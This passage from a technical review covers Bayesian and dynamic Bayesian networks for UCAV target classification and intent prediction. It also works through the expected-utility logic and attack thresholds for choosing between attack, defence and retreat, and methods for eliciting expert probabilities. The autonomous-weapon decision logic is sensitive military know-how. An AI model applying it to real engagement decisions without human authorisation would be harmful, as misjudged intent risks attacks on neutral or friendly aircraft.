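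The method in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* is vulnerable to this mistake. It uses the belief about the aircraft's type to make a new estimate of intent for every one-second window, then combines the estimates with a rule meant for independent evidence.

Counting the type once is better, but its influence then fades even though the aircraft remains a fighter, because the transition model in the example pulls the probability of every intent towards 0.25. Making the transition probabilities depend on the type corrects this, since a fighter that changes its mission is more likely to switch to assault than an early-warning aircraft is.

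The example's transition model is equivalent to an 80% chance of keeping the previous intent and a 20% chance of redrawing it from four equally likely intents. With equal priors, the tables imply that 71% of fighters are on an assault. If the intent is instead redrawn from the distribution for fighters, the probability of assault in the second time slice is 0.67.

Other observations also persist from slice to slice, though less completely than type. An early-warning aircraft on a circular patrol approaches for half of each circle. If that half lasts ten slices and the model treats them as independent, the ten observations of "approaching" together favour assault over patrol by about 360 to 1, before the transition model weakens their effect. A dynamic network built this way could therefore misjudge the patrol more badly than the static one did. Adding an arrow from relative motion in one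 slice to relative motion in the next corrects the problem by letting the network account for an approaching aircraft's tendency to keep approaching whatever its intent.

Networks that use events as evidence are less prone to this repetition, because each event, such as a missile launch, counts only once. *Situation assessment for beyond-visual-range air combat situation assessment* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2013) used threat events as the input to a DBN and tried it on a simulated engagement between two fighters.

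### Delay against false alarms

The transition model determines how much evidence it takes to change an estimate. Suppose a fighter has patrolled for so long that its intent to patrol is practically certain, and then it approaches fast at medium relative height. The next table gives the probability of assault when the model's chance of a change in intent is 15% per slice, as in the example above, and when it is 0.3%.

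| Slices of fast approach | 15% chance of change | 0.3% chance of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Assault becomes the most likely intent after two time slices in the first model and four in the second, so the second model detects a real attack two slices later. If the fighter is only starting a new leg of its patrol, two slices of approach raise the probability of assault to 0.67 in the first model, which is a false alarm, and to 0.04 in the second. Adjusting the transition model can reduce either the delay or the false alarms only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires observations that distinguish the intents better.

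A transition probability is meaningful only for a particular slice length. With one-second slices, a 15% chance of change per slice means that an intent lasts 6.7 seconds on average, and a 0.3% chance means that it lasts about five and a half minutes. An engineer who shortens the slices to half a second must raise the probability of continuing from 0.85 to about 0.92. Otherwise, adversaries in the model will change their intent twice as often.

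A fixed transition table also makes a change equally likely in every time slice, however long the intent has lasted. Liang and colleagues avoid this by separating changes of intent from the arrival of sensor data. In their main model, a target's destination stays the same until it jumps to a new one, and the time between jumps follows a gamma distribution, which can make both very short and very long intervals unlikely. Between jumps, the destination pulls on the target like a spring, while drag limits the target's speed.

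Liang and colleagues tested their methods on real radar measurements as well as simulated data, which is unusual in this field. However, they use "intent" to mean a place, such as a drone's next waypoint, so predicting it correctly doesn't show that a model can distinguish an assault from a patrol.

*Bayesian Intent Prediction in Object Tracking Using Bridging Distributions* (2015) describes a method for targets whose destination never changes. For each possible destination, it runs one Kalman filter per assumed arrival time, and it updates the destination probabilities after every observation. Because no transition model weakens the old evidence, the probability of one destination can get very close to 1 and then be very slow to fall if the target does change destination. If the fighter's intent were treated as fixed, it would take about 20 slices of fast approach to outweigh ten slices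 of slow flight away from the UCAV.

In each window, the evidential method measures how far the new evidence about intent differs from the accumulated belief. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the method discards the history and keeps only the new evidence. This lets it detect a change quickly, but a single false reading can erase a long and accurate record.

The method identified intent correctly in 93% of cases on synthetic tracks. However, the dataset defines an attack as flight in which the target points towards the observing aircraft and closes on it, and the classifier's inputs include measures of both. Its accuracy therefore mainly reflects its ability to recognise a manoeuvre rather than to infer intent.

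### Exact and approximate calculation

For one aircraft with four intents, the prediction step takes only 16 multiplications, and the answer is exact. Summing the probabilities of all possible histories would give the same answer, but 20 slices have about 1.1 trillion histories. Filtering avoids enumerating them by merging all the histories that end in the same intent.

Chen, Gao and Fan (2010), in *Inference Algorithm of Variable Structure DDBNs and Multi-target Recognition*, similarly reduced the computation needed for networks whose structure changes between time slices. Computation in their algorithm grows linearly with the number of slices, whereas in earlier algorithms it grew exponentially. They adapted the forward-backward algorithm, whose forward pass is filtering. The backward pass uses later evidence to correct earlier estimates, which helps an analyst reconstruct an encounter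 but comes too late for decisions made during it.

Intent is harder to infer when several aircraft coordinate their actions, because an exact filter must consider every combination of their intents. Four aircraft have 256 combinations, but ten have more than a million, and a full transition table for those ten would have more than a trillion entries. Running a separate filter for each aircraft avoids this growth but loses connections between them, such as the one between the jamming and the fighter's attack.

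Approximate methods give up some accuracy to reduce computation. A particle filter represents the posterior with many particles, each a guess at the hidden state. In each time slice, the program moves every particle at random according to the transition model and weights it by the likelihood of the new evidence. It then copies the particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. The share of particles with a given intent approximates that intent's probability.

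Random sampling can miss unlikely intents. With 200 particles, there is about a 13% chance that none of them represents an intent with probability 0.01. If that intent is an assault, the filter may respond late because it has no assault particle to copy when evidence of the assault arrives.

Liang and colleagues use a Rao-Blackwellised particle filter, which samples only what it can't calculate exactly. In their main model, the particles represent the times at which the target's destination changes. Given those times, a Kalman filter can calculate the target's position, velocity and destination.

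### A changing number of objects

The imaginary mission has four aircraft throughout. In a real operation the number changes, and it may be unclear whether two reports concern the same object. *Network Fragments* (Laskey and Mahoney, 2013), a paper from about 1997 that later went online, describes an analyst who receives a report of a radar signal typical of an SA-6 surface-to-air missile battery. An earlier image showed an unidentified unit in the area the signal came from. Another report, from several hours ago, was of the same kind of radar in an area that hardly overlaps with the new signal's. The new signal could come from the unit in the image, from the battery in the old report if it has moved, or from a battery that nobody has seen before.

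A network with a fixed set of variables can't represent this situation, because the number of batteries is uncertain. Some variables also apply only to certain objects. For example, a radar's mode is a key clue to what a missile battery is doing, but many military units have no radar.

Laskey and Mahoney store the knowledge in network fragments instead. A fragment is a small group of related variables and their probabilities, with blanks for details such as the unit's identity and the time. One fragment relates a missile unit's activity to how long it stays in one place. When a report suggests a new unit, the software fills in the blanks and adds the resulting copy to the network. If several fragments affect the same variable, a rule chosen by the designer combines their influences.

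Multi-entity Bayesian networks develop this idea into a formal language, with logical conditions that state when each fragment applies. *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (Park and Laskey, 2018) illustrates it with a target approaching critical infrastructure. One fragment makes the target's speed depend on its previous speed, and the danger to the infrastructure depends on the target's speed. The software builds an ordinary Bayesian network from the fragments for one target, one site and three points in time. A second target would need more copies of the fragments but no new probability tables.

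This notation can also avoid counting an aircraft's type repeatedly. Intent has blanks for the aircraft and the time, so the software creates a new intent variable in every slice, while type has a blank only for the aircraft, so all the slices share one type variable. Rewritten this way, Li and colleagues' network would have 31 variables for one aircraft over three slices and 124 for four. Another fragment could link one aircraft's jamming to another's assault, but the software would then have to calculate the two aircraft's intents together.

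Pang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Role-based Bayesian decision framework for autonomous unmanned systems*, use a multi-entity network for a team of unmanned air and ground vehicles. Their checklist comparing methods includes modular design and reusable knowledge as features that multi-entity networks have and DBNs lack, but it provides no evidence about which method infers intent more accurately.

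### Threats that appear and vanish

A more limited solution keeps the DBN but lets its structure change between time slices. Gao, Chen and Shi (2011), in *Study on the mechanism of structure-variable dynamic Bayesian networks*, argue that a variable structure suits unstable processes, whereas ordinary DBNs describe stable ones. They treat a network with missing data as a special case, which makes sense because a node without a reading drops out of the calculation. Earlier algorithms for these networks accepted only definite observations, and they propose a faster one to address this limitation.

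*Developing an effective algorithm for dynamic UAV path planning* (Gao, Ren and Chen, 2012) applies a variable structure to pop-up threats, such as an enemy helicopter or a ground-based air defence system that appears without warning. The UAV has to cross a dangerous area as safely as possible while the threat moves and information about it is incomplete. The two-dimensional model represents the danger as a circle centred on the threat.

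Díaz de León Torres and colleagues describe time slices in which the root variable is the probability of threat. Below it are the distance to the threat, whether that distance is growing or shrinking, the radius of the circle, and the angle between the UAV's and the threat's directions of motion. Other variables represent how complete the information is and how likely the UAV is to meet a threat if it keeps its present direction.

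When the threat disappears from view, a Kalman filter estimates its position, speed, acceleration and direction from earlier measurements, so the network can keep updating the probability of threat. This works best for short gaps, because the threat may turn while out of sight and the filter has no new measurements to correct its estimate.

The probability of threat then goes to a path planner that uses model predictive control. The planner plans several steps ahead, and after the UAV flies the first part, it plans again with new information. In simulations, the program calculated each new position in less time than the UAV needed to fly there, so it could run during a flight. *Hybrid Variable Structure DBN Mission Decision-Making Method for UAV Swarm* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) later used a variable-structure network to assess a swarm's own condition as well as the threats to it. This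 network includes continuous variables, which reduces the need to sort measurements into bands.

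## Choosing between attack, defence and retreat

After three time slices, the network in the earlier example gave a probability of 0.854 that the fighter was on an assault. This probability is only about the fighter, and doesn't account for whether the UCAV would win an exchange of missiles or how bad it would be to shoot down an aircraft that was merely patrolling. A fully armed UCAV and one with no missiles left could both arrive at 0.854, although only the armed one can attack.

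Designers have turned situation assessments into choices between attack, defence and retreat using fixed rules, utilities that measure how good or bad each outcome would be, and planning methods that evaluate sequences of actions.

### Rules and thresholds

The simplest rule is a threshold, such as attacking whenever the probability of assault exceeds 0.9. It takes almost no computation, and testers can easily check it. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and the network provides no basis for the choice. In the third slice, the UCAV would attack the fighter with a threshold of 0.8 but not with one of 0.9.

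Rules can also combine several conditions, and some designers use them alongside a network. Geng, Kong and Ma (2014), in *Study on tactical decision of UAV medium-range air combat*, consult a set of rules first, which keeps the decision fast, and add a fuzzy Bayesian network to deal with uncertainty. *Cooperative Combat Decision-making Research for Multi UAVs* uses Bayesian inference to assess a fight between equal numbers of aircraft and the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, to assign each UAV an opponent. Finally, rules based on the two aircraft's relative situation select the manoeuvre.

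### When the network's output is an action

Another approach makes the decision itself a node in the network. *Mission decision-making for UAV under dynamic environment* (2010) does this with a variable-structure DBN that combines the threat level, the target's value and the situation into a choice of mission. In simulation, the network handled threats that appeared without warning.

No published UCAV network appears to have attack, defence and retreat as its outputs. The 2010 network from Wuxi uses these words for the adversary's situation. The closest match is *Formation Cooperative Intelligent Tactical Decision Making Based on Bayesian Network Model* (2024), a study in the journal *Drones*, whose network chooses among five tactics:

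| Tactic | When the UAV uses it |
|---|---|
| Head-on attack | Its radar and missiles outrange the target's |
| Attack from one or both flanks | The target's radar and missiles have much the longer range |
| Low approach, then a climb to attack | Its radar sees upwards better than the target's sees downwards |
| Turn side-on, then attack from the side | Its radar and missiles are clearly worse and the aircraft meet head-on |
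| Evasion | The target's radar has found it, but the target cannot yet fire |

Four of the five options are attacks, and none is a retreat. Even a UAV with clearly inferior radar and missiles looks for a better angle from which to attack instead of retreating.

The network has five inputs: the UAV's advantage in angle, missile range and radar, the distance to the target, and whether the enemy has launched a missile. The first three can be positive, neutral or negative, and the other two have two values each, which makes 108 combinations. Seven fixed rules map these combinations to tactics.

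None of the inputs concerns intent, so the method couldn't tell an attacker from a bystander. Before the network chooses a tactic, a separate program ranks the opponents by how soon the UAV could intercept them if both flew straight at constant speed, and treats a shorter time as a greater threat. A slow aircraft passing nearby would therefore rank as a serious threat. This is harmless in a simulation where every blue aircraft is an enemy.

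A tactic's probability is easy to mistake for its chance of success. If the network gives "head-on attack" 0.6, that number measures how well the tactic fits the rules. The people who wrote the rules built in their view of which risks are worth taking, but did not record it as a separate number, so if a commander became more worried about losing aircraft, someone would have to revise the rules one by one.

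The study tested the network in simulated two-against-two fights, with equal numbers of missiles on each side. The main comparison, over 30 engagements, was with particle swarm optimisation, which searches for a good solution by moving many candidate solutions around together. The network generally scored higher and lost fewer aircraft on average. However, the opponents followed the same set waypoints throughout, so the comparison doesn't show how either method would perform against an enemy that manoeuvres in response.

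The scores are weaker evidence than the losses, because the researchers chose the weights themselves. Height counted for 0.53 of the score, speed for 0.25, time for 0.12 and weapons for 0.10. Winning the fight affected the score only through the weapons term, so a method could score well by keeping its aircraft high. In an earlier experiment, which compared the two sides, the weights were 0.49 for height, 0.31 for speed and 0.20 for weapons, and time was not counted.

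A further experiment used opponents that did react, turning away when a red aircraft came too close and firing when one entered their attack zone. The study describes one round of this fight, in which red's wingman shot down one opponent and the pair then attacked the other.

### Expected utility

Separating the probabilities from the values makes both easier to examine. The expected utility of an action is its average utility over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

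EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | evidence) × U(action, outcome)

For the fighter, suppose there are three possible outcomes. It may be on an assault while the UCAV has the advantage, on an assault while the UCAV lacks the advantage, or not on an assault at all. Defending means evading and jamming while staying in the area, and retreating means leaving it. The following utilities are invented:

| Action | Assault, with the advantage | Assault, without it | No assault |
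|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | −80 | −300 |
| Defend | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Retreat | 0 | 40 | −20 |

Retreating from an aircraft that is not attacking carries a penalty of 20 because the UCAV abandons its mission unnecessarily. Attacking such an aircraft carries a penalty of 300 because it may be neutral, friendly or carrying passengers.

If the UCAV would have the advantage in 70% of assaults, the probabilities of the three outcomes are 0.854 × 0.7 = 0.598, 0.854 × 0.3 = 0.256, and 0.146. The expected utility of attacking is then:

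0.598 × 100 − 0.256 × 80 − 0.146 × 300 = −4.5

Defending has an expected utility of 23.9 and retreating 7.3, so the UCAV should defend, even though it is probably under attack and would probably win. The next table also shows what happens when the UCAV is less likely to have the advantage, and when the penalty for attacking a non-attacker is smaller.

| Chance of advantage | Penalty | Attack | Defend | Retreat |
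|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 300 | −4.5 | **23.9** | 7.3 |
| 0.2 | 300 | −81.4 | 6.8 | **24.4** |
| 0.7 | 50 | **32.0** | 23.9 | 7.3 |

The probability of assault is 0.854 in every row, but each row has a different best action. The first and second rows differ in a fact about the two aircraft, which better sensors might establish. The first and third rows differ in the penalty, which is a judgement about how much worse it is to attack the wrong aircraft than to miss an opportunity. No observation of the fighter could show whether 300 or 50 is right. In this example, attacking becomes the best choice when the penalty is below about 105.

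The same numbers show where a threshold should come from. Compared with defending, attacking gains 60 if there is an assault and the UCAV has the advantage, and loses 80 if there is an assault and it doesn't. With a 70% chance of advantage, the average gain when there is an assault is 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 80 = 18. Attacking is better than defending if the probability of assault exceeds

penalty / (penalty + average gain)

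which is 300/318, or 0.943.

| Chance of advantage | Threshold, penalty 300 | Threshold, penalty 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Below 0.57 | Never attack | Never attack |

With a penalty of 300, a fixed threshold of 0.9 is right only if the chance of advantage is about 0.81. If that chance is below 0.57, attacking is worse than defending even when an assault is certain.

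When the threshold is high, a small error in the probability can change the decision. With a 70% chance of advantage, the static network's probability of 0.947 would have been just high enough to make attacking the best choice. The 0.994 that came from counting the aircraft's type in every slice would also have changed the choice from defence to attack.

Some requirements do not fit into a utility table. A high enough probability of assault can outweigh any finite penalty, so to ban firing at certain objects absolutely, the system must remove that action from the list before the calculation starts. Requiring human approval for weapon release is a similar constraint. The model in *Autonomous attack decision-making of UCAV based on ABFCM model framework* (Chen, Xu and Gao, 2017) allows for an operator. It has three levels, for processing information, reasoning about the decision, and interaction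 between human and vehicle. The reasoning uses fuzzy cognitive maps instead of Bayesian networks. In these maps, causes strengthen or weaken their effects through weighted links.

### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram adds decisions and utilities to a Bayesian network. *Modeling Air Combat with Influence Diagrams* (Bergdahl, 2013), a student thesis written with the Swedish aircraft maker Saab, explains the usual notation, in which ovals are uncertain variables, squares are decisions and diamonds are utilities. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the decision-maker knows the variable's value before choosing. The utility node has one number for every combination of its parents' values.

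In the worked example, intent, advantage and action would all be parents of the utility node. The diagram could also be used to calculate the value of an extra observation. Suppose the UCAV could find out for certain, before acting, whether it would have the advantage, and that the answer has no bearing on the fighter's intent. It would attack if it had the advantage, with an expected utility of 41.6, and retreat if it didn't, with 31.2. The probability-weighted average is 38.5, which is 14.6 more than the 23.9 from defending without this knowledge. Switching on a radar to find out would be worthwhile if the risk of revealing the UCAV's position reduced expected utility by less than 14.6.

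Virtanen, Raivio and Hämäläinen (1999), in *Decision Theoretical Approach to Pilot Simulation*, used an influence diagram to model how a pilot chooses manoeuvres in combat between two aircraft. For each manoeuvre, the model assigns a probability and a utility to each possible combat situation. They also used Bayesian reasoning to evaluate sensor information that reduces uncertainty, and sensitivity analysis to find which factors most affect the choice. They intended the model for analysing single decisions and for flying aircraft automatically in simulators.

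Their calculation produces the full probability distribution of each manoeuvre's utility, not just the average. In the third case above, attacking has the highest average utility, 32.0, but a 40% chance of a negative result, while defending never scores below 0. In theory, the utilities assigned to the outcomes should already include any dislike of risk, but a commander who sees the distribution may realise that those utilities were wrong.

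Bergdahl rebuilt a later version of this kind of model, in which both pilots make decisions. It covers close-range gun fights. Each pilot controls the throttle, the bank angle and the load factor, which is the ratio of lift to weight. A pilot uses the distance and two angles describing which way the aircraft point to estimate the probability of being in each of four combat states. Each state has its own utility function, so a pilot can value one manoeuvre when ahead and another when in danger. The pilot then weights the utilities by those probabilities and chooses the manoeuvres with the highest total.

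*Autonomous air combat maneuver decision using Bayesian inference and moving horizon optimization* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2018) applies similar ideas to a UCAV. Its four states are advantage, disadvantage, mutual safety and mutual disadvantage. Each has likelihood functions for the distance and for one angle per aircraft. For both advantage and disadvantage, the likelihood of the distance falls linearly from 1 at zero distance to 0 at a set range, so only the angles can distinguish these two states from each other. For mutual safety, the likelihood rises from 0 to 1 over the same interval and then stays at 1.

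Beyond the set range, every state except mutual safety has a likelihood of zero. This is a strong assumption, because an opponent with a better missile may be dangerous from farther away. Without a transition model, one reading beyond that range would also rule out the other three states permanently.

States of this kind could provide the probability of advantage needed for the worked decision, but they can't replace the estimate of intent. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Bergdahl includes a state in which the other aircraft is not an opponent. Their models assume that somebody has already decided there is a fight, so they can't account for the penalty of 300, which had the largest effect on the choice between attack and defence.

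Utilities can also differ between members of a team. In Pang and colleagues' work, the same events produce different scores for unmanned vehicles with different roles. When an unmanned aircraft came under attack as the team entered a city, searching scored 7.5 for the vehicle guarding the team and hiding scored −7.5. For a vehicle following it, hiding scored 4.5 and searching 0.03. When the attack came on an open road, the follower's scores were much closer, at 1.32 for hiding and 1.22 for marching on, so a small change in one utility could have reversed the decision.

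In their checklist of methods, Pang and colleagues mark DBNs as lacking utility-based decisions, which is correct for a DBN on its own. They mark "DID", presumably the dynamic influence diagram, the same way, although influence diagrams include utilities by definition.

### Planning several steps ahead

The worked decision treats the choice as final. In a real encounter, the UCAV could defend for a few seconds, learn more and then attack. A Markov decision process (MDP) represents such choices with a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The value of a state is the best total reward that the UCAV can expect from there onwards:

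V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the UCAV could wait one time slice and then know for certain whether the fighter was attacking. If the fighter was attacking and the UCAV had a 70% chance of advantage, the UCAV would attack, with an expected utility of 46. If the fighter wasn't attacking, the UCAV would defend, with a utility of 0. Waiting would then be worth 0.854 × 46 = 39.3, compared with 23.9 for defending at once. But waiting may let the fighter reach a better position. If the delay cut the chance of advantage to 60%, waiting would be worth 23.9, the same as defending at once. At 50%, it would be worth only 17.1.

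An ordinary MDP requires the current state to be known, but the fighter's intent is hidden. A *partially observable* MDP uses the posterior as its state, so the aircraft can plan actions specifically to improve its estimate. However, the posterior can take infinitely many values, which makes exact planning much harder. A common shortcut is to estimate the situation with the DBN and plan as if the estimate were correct, but this ignores the value of gathering more information.

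Even an ordinary MDP becomes large quickly. Two aircraft on a map of 20 by 20 cells have 160,000 combinations of positions, before the model includes headings, fuel or missiles. *A Novel MDP Decomposition Framework for Scalable UAV Mission Planning* (Quamar, Nasir and ELFerik, 2025) describes solving large MDPs as a computational bottleneck and proposes breaking the problem into parts in two stages.

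Bergdahl limits the computation with model predictive control, as in the path planner for pop-up threats, and looks only a few steps ahead each time. If each of the three controls had three settings, even five steps would allow more than 14 million sequences, ignoring the opponent's replies. With a short horizon, the planner can miss a manoeuvre whose benefit comes only later. The plan also depends on a model of the opponent. Bergdahl assumes by default that the opponent is equally likely to choose any available manoeuvre. A skilled pilot would not choose at random, and part of the thesis compares this assumption with others.

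A reinforcement learning system learns from rewards in repeated simulations, so its designers don't have to write out the whole plan. In *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, a UAV has to reach a target area without an enemy drone catching it. In the simulated cases, it flew straight in when it could arrive before the enemy intercepted it. Otherwise it made a detour, waited for the enemy to leave or slipped through a gap in a blockade. The designers still had to choose the rewards, which, like utilities, are value judgements.

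Frey, Attmanspacher and Schulte (2022), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network and Markov Decision Process*, combine the two methods in a system for crewed aircraft, such as helicopters, that operate with UAVs. The system assesses the threat and proposes tasks for the UAVs, because a busy pilot may not use them well. In experiments with predefined scenarios, its threat assessments and decisions agreed with those of human operators in most cases. This suggests that pilots would find the proposals reasonable, but it does not show that the proposals were correct.

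Frey (2024), in the dissertation *Taktische Analyse- und Aufklärungsassistentin (TakARA)*, built this approach into a transport helicopter simulator at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. The assistant represents the situation with influence maps, which give each cell of the terrain a value, such as its threat level. It recommends plans, and the pilot can change them or ask for others. In the experiments, the assistant made the available UAVs more effective and made pilots feel more secure. Its main job is planning reconnaissance rather than attacks, so a bad recommendation would usually send a sensor to the wrong place.

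## How expert judgement becomes a network

The worked examples used assumed numbers, such as a 15% chance that an intent changes in any time slice and a penalty of 300 for attacking the wrong aircraft. A working system needs values that can be justified, and specialists have to supply most of them. Expert elicitation is the procedure for turning their judgement into a network's structure and numbers.

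### What the experts supply

Experts usually settle the structure first. They name the variables, list the values each can take (including the possible intents), and decide which variables to connect with arrows. Then they supply the priors, the conditional probability tables and the transition model. If the network also chooses an action, someone must supply utilities.

Some of these numbers can be measured. Engineers can find a radar's height error by tracking an aircraft whose height they know, so an expert's estimate is needed only until someone runs that test. How often an enemy fighter turns towards its target before attacking is also a matter of fact, but there may be no record of it. No test can settle what counts as a "high" threat, because that is a judgement. Two officers who agree about everything an aircraft is doing may still disagree about whether the threat is "high", so they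 need a shared definition before anyone asks them for a probability.

Utilities are judgements too. *Bayesian Network meta-models from combat simulation for Defence decision analysis*, by Shahzad, Mascaro and colleagues, compares three armoured vehicles in a simulated land battle. They used the loss of one friendly infantry soldier as the unit and expressed every other outcome as a ratio to it. Losing one of the vehicles counted as losing 15 soldiers and losing a tank as losing 8, while destroying an enemy tank was worth 4 and completing the mission 100. With these weights the three vehicles scored −30.1, 8.2 and 9.8. Shahzad and colleagues say that they chose the 100 arbitrarily and that the example is only an illustration. They gave no utility for shooting at the wrong target, which mattered most in the UCAV's choice between attack and defence.

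### Why the questions multiply

The size of a probability table depends on the node's parents. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, give the number of probabilities that one node needs:

N = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ) × (c − 1)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the numbers of values the parents can take, and c is the number the node itself can take. A node with four values and five three-value parents has a table with 3⁵ = 243 columns. The four probabilities in each column sum to one, so the expert has to supply only three of them, or 729 for the whole table. This is almost ten times as many as in Li and colleagues' entire network, and at a minute each they would take about 12 hours. If the node also depends on its own value in the previous time slice, the total rises to 2,916.

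Li and colleagues kept their network small by pointing the arrows from intent to the evidence, so that no node has more than one parent. Conditional probability tables become large when one node combines several factors, such as a threat level that depends on an aircraft's type, distance, speed, weapons and radar mode.

In *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, a paper from Australia's defence research organisation, Das writes that an expert filling in such a table gives mostly consistent answers over short stretches, but that boredom and fatigue make it almost impossible to keep the same standard throughout. Some columns also describe situations that the expert can't imagine, such as Das's example of a company with untrained staff, incompetent managers and very high morale. A pilot would have similar trouble with an early-warning aircraft diving at a ship, since nothing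 in the pilot's experience suggests what the aircraft would do next.

### Filling a table from fewer answers

Several methods calculate most of the table from a small number of answers. Noisy-OR suits a yes-or-no effect that any of several causes can produce. Suppose that a broken transponder, on its own, makes an aircraft fail to answer a friend-or-foe query 80% of the time, and that jamming does so 60% of the time. If both are present, a reply gets through only when neither cause prevents it:

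P(no reply | fault and jamming) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92

With five possible causes, noisy-OR requires five numbers from the expert instead of 32. It assumes that each cause acts independently and that the effect never occurs without one of them, although some versions add a small probability for unlisted causes. It fails when causes reinforce each other. If a closing fighter and a tracking radar each lead to an attack 10% of the time on their own, noisy-OR gives 19% for the two together, even if every pilot consulted would say 80%. Das found that parent variables seldom act independently in the defence networks that the Australian organisation needed.

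The ranked nodes method is for variables whose values run from low to high. It divides a scale from 0 to 1 into equal parts, so "low" covers the bottom third, "medium" the middle third and "high" the top third. A weighted average of the parents' positions gives a centre for the child, and a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1 spreads probability around that centre. Suppose threat depends on closeness and armament, and closeness has twice the weight. If closeness is high and armament is medium, using the midpoint of each third gives a centre of (2 × 5/6 + 1/2)/3, or 0.72. The probability of a high threat is then 0.71 if the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, but 0.57 if it is 0.2. The standard deviation therefore has a large effect on the answer, although it means little to most pilots. The method can't be used for intent, because patrol, reconnaissance, jamming and assault have no natural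 order.

Interpolation methods take some columns from the expert and calculate the others. In Das's version, the expert takes each value of each parent in turn, imagines the other parents in whatever states normally go with it, and gives the child's probabilities for that situation. The expert also gives each parent a weight, and the method fills in the remaining columns with weighted averages of those answers. For a five-value node with three five-value parents, this cuts the number of columns the expert must judge from 125 to 15, and avoids the combinations that nobody can imagine. But an average always lies between its inputs, so if no single answer puts the probability of assault above 0.7, no combination of warning signs can raise it above 0.7.

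A designer can also split the table by adding an intermediate node. For example, three of the five parents can feed a three-value node such as "ability to attack", which then feeds the threat level along with the other two parents. The two smaller tables need 54 and 81 numbers. The split assumes that the three grouped factors matter only through their combined value. *Information fusion using Bayesian multinets* (Bladon and Hall, 2004) instead splits a whole threat assessment network into simpler models, one for each class of threat. A specialist on sea-skimming missiles then doesn't have to answer questions that make sense only for helicopters.

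For the node with 729 numbers, the methods compare as follows. Noisy-MAX is the version of noisy-OR for variables with more than two values.

| Method | What experts supply | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 729 numbers | None about how the parents combine |
| Splitting off three parents | 135 numbers | The three matter only through their combined value |
| Das's weighted sum | 45 numbers and five weights | Every column is an average of the judged ones |
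| Noisy-MAX | 30 numbers | Each parent acts separately |
| Ranked nodes | Five weights and a spread | All values run from low to high |

Drury and colleagues measured how much accuracy such shortcuts lose. They tried to reproduce a table of 24 probabilities of anxiety, taken from a medical network based on 205,087 health records, with fewer numbers. Splitting needed 8 numbers and was off by about 0.02 per entry on average. A generalisation of noisy-OR needed 9 and had about the same error. A mixed method that first groups the parents that interact needed 14 and was off by 0.015. These are best cases, because a computer chose the numbers by comparing them with the correct table, which an expert on air combat doesn't have. Anxiety was also rare in many of the groups, and an error of 0.02 matters more for a probability of 0.03 than for one of 0.5.

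The choice of method can matter more than those errors suggest. Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*, built two networks for choosing software features and screen designs at a university-based software laboratory in Brazil. They filled the large tables in each network once with Das's method and once with ranked nodes, keeping the graph, priors and evidence the same. Das's method gave the result the experts expected in 13 of 15 test scenarios, and ranked nodes in 8. Both methods put the options the laboratory's project teams had chosen at or near the top, but one screen design had a 70% probability of high value with Das's method and 5% with ranked nodes. The two methods were almost interchangeable for drawing up a shortlist, but a UCAV that compares a probability with a threshold of 0.94 would need much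 closer agreement.

### Asking the questions

A good panel includes people who have seen the problem from different positions, such as fighter pilots, naval air-defence officers and intelligence analysts. Five pilots from one squadron have had the same training and may all be wrong in the same way. It also helps to keep a few specialists off the panel so that they can review the finished network.

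Questions about frequencies are easier to answer than questions about abstract probabilities. "Of 100 fighters on patrol, how many would turn towards you?" states the condition explicitly, which helps because experts easily lose sight of it. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) gives the example that most experts, when asked for the probability of throat cancer in a non-smoker, tend to give the probability for the whole population.

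The same mistake would have affected the first example of Bayes' rule, in which 10% of non-attacking aircraft turned towards the UCAV, compared with 24% of all aircraft. Using 24% for the non-attackers would have lowered the posterior probability of attack from 0.67 to 0.45. The 2009 paper recommends asking for overall rates where possible, because experts find them easiest. If an expert knows that 24% of all aircraft turn, that 20% are attackers and that 80% of attackers turn, then the rate for non-attackers must be 10%.

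The form of the question also affects the answer. In a Cranfield University thesis on intelligence analysis, Carr found that people's views about which information was important varied with the elicitation technique. Conditional probabilities gave the least trouble. Carr advises using likelihoods only with people who regularly work with uncertain information or ratios. An expert who can't give a number may still be sure that, for example, attackers approach more often than patrols do, and a learning program can use that ordering as a constraint.

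Drury and colleagues describe three established procedures for gathering judgements from a group of experts. In the Delphi method, the experts stay anonymous and revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, they discuss the question with a facilitator before giving numbers, then work towards a consensus. In the IDEA protocol, each expert investigates the question and gives a private estimate. The group then discusses the reasons, each expert revises their estimate in private, and the organiser combines the results mathematically. Private answers are particularly useful in a military group, where a captain may hesitate to contradict a colonel.

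None of these procedures reduces the number of questions, and each takes a lot of time. Drury and colleagues cite UK government guidance that recommends starting with rough estimates and saving formal elicitation for the variables that need it. A UCAV designer could vary each estimate in turn and convene the panel only for those that change the chosen action.

### Combining the answers

After discussion, the experts may still disagree. The usual way to combine their probabilities is a linear pool, which is a weighted average:

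P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

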